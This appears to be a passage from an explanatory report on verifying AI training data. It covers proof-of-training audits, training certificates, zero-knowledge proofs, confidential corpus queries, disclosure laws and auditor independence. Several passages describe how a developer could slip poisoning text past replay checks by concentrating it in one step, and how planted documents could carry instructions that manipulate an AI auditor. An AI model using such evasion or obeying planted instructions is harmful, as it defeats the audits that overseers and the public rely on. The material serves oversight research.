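1. The starting weights and the order of the documents must follow from a random seed computed from the data's hashes. Changing the data changes the order, which makes it very hard to invent a matching history afterwards.
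2. A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it. The auditor tests a sample of documents on the saved copies to see whether this improvement appears at the right time.
3. The auditor repeats a few stretches of training and compares the results with the saved copies.

With a 1% sample of the documents, the first two checks take about 1.3% of training compute, or $230,000 for the reference model. Repeating stretches of training adds to that cost. Choi and colleagues tested the method on models with up to 1 billion parameters. It can detect that a developer skipped some of the declared data, but it can miss a modest amount of undeclared text if the developer adds it in only a few places. For this reason, Choi and colleagues say the method can't yet detect copyright violations or planted behaviours. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning.

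*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a newer system that works during training. It records hashes of the data and a small projection of the model's weights at every step, then randomly chooses 1% of the steps to replay. The resulting certificate can show whether a particular piece of text was in the training data. In a test with a 2-billion-parameter model, the system lengthened training by at most 19%. The same slowdown would add about $3.4 million to the cost of the reference model.

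Liu and Sharma report that their system would almost certainly detect enough undeclared text to poison a model, but their tests spread this text evenly through training. If replay is the only way to catch a false step, a developer who adds undeclared text in 250 separate steps has an 8% chance of escaping detection, which rises to 99% if all the text goes into a single step. Concentrating the text may weaken the attack, because Souly and colleagues found that models needed more planted documents when each batch contained many of them. The practical version of Liu and Sharma's system also assumes that the developer can't forge the output of a disguised program running on the developer's own machines.

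Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this kind of trust. They let anyone check a calculation without seeing its private inputs, but the proofs are very slow to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of a lightweight form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving the reference model's training would cost about $18 billion. Secure hardware is much faster, but the auditor must trust its manufacturer.

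Proving a narrower claim can keep the computation manageable. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer commits to a finished model before the auditor chooses test texts, then proves how well the model does on them. Proving the main calculations took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. The proof establishes the model's performance on those texts, but not which documents it was trained on.

### Answering without releasing the text

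An auditor doesn't always need to see the corpus. The developer could keep the index and return only a count, a yes or no, or the name of a source. Choi and colleagues suggest running their checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, with the developer handing over only hashes.

Even counts can reveal text if the developer allows unlimited queries. Someone who knows the first ten words of a private document could try every possible eleventh word, see which one still gives a match, and continue from there. The developer would have to limit the number of queries or accept only complete works that the person asking already has.

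A trusted AI system could handle less precise questions by reading the confidential text and reporting only a conclusion. In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that such a system was one to four years away and said it would need better resistance to manipulation. Manipulation is a particular concern in a corpus audit because planted documents could contain instructions for the system reading them.

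### What the law requires

California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish a summary of their training data since January 1, 2026. The summary covers 12 topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected them. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works. The law also sets no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law.

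The EU's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" that includes the list of top scraped domains described earlier. Both laws therefore help most with the question of share.

The first disclosures have been vague. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) cites OpenAI's, which lists broad categories such as public internet sources, licensed datasets and user data. Orr argues that more detail about the contents wouldn't be enough, because outsiders also need to know why developers chose some data and left out the rest.

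### Reasons for secrecy

xAI, which develops the Grok models, is challenging the California law in court. It says that even a partial list of sources could tell competitors what data to collect, and that the law unconstitutionally forces it to speak and takes its trade secrets. California replies that the law asks only for factual, high-level descriptions, and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. A federal judge refused to block the law in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit appeals court heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and hadn't published a decision as of November 28, according to Popular AI.

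Restricted queries would address much of the concern about competitors, since an auditor could learn whether a book is in the corpus without learning how the developer selected the rest. They wouldn't remove the legal risk, because reliable confirmation that one book is in the corpus might be all its author needs to sue. Orr says copyright lawsuits have given developers a reason to be secretive.

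*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that zero-knowledge proofs of training hide the data and the model but reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret too.

There is also a security argument for withholding attribution results. Matlin and colleagues warn that a map of which sources shape a model's abilities could help someone decide where to plant text. This is a good reason not to publish the results in full, but a weaker reason to withhold them from an auditor who keeps them confidential.

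Developers might accept auditors who work inside the company. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outside evaluators about as much access as the company's own risk teams, mainly to verify a slowdown in AI development. The evaluators could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but it couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

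Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports objections from two people who work on AI auditing and regulation. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks that the right to redact defeats the purpose of an audit. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, worries that auditors who work alongside a company's staff will lose their independence. Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people more than to documents, because a million documents can be as useless as none.
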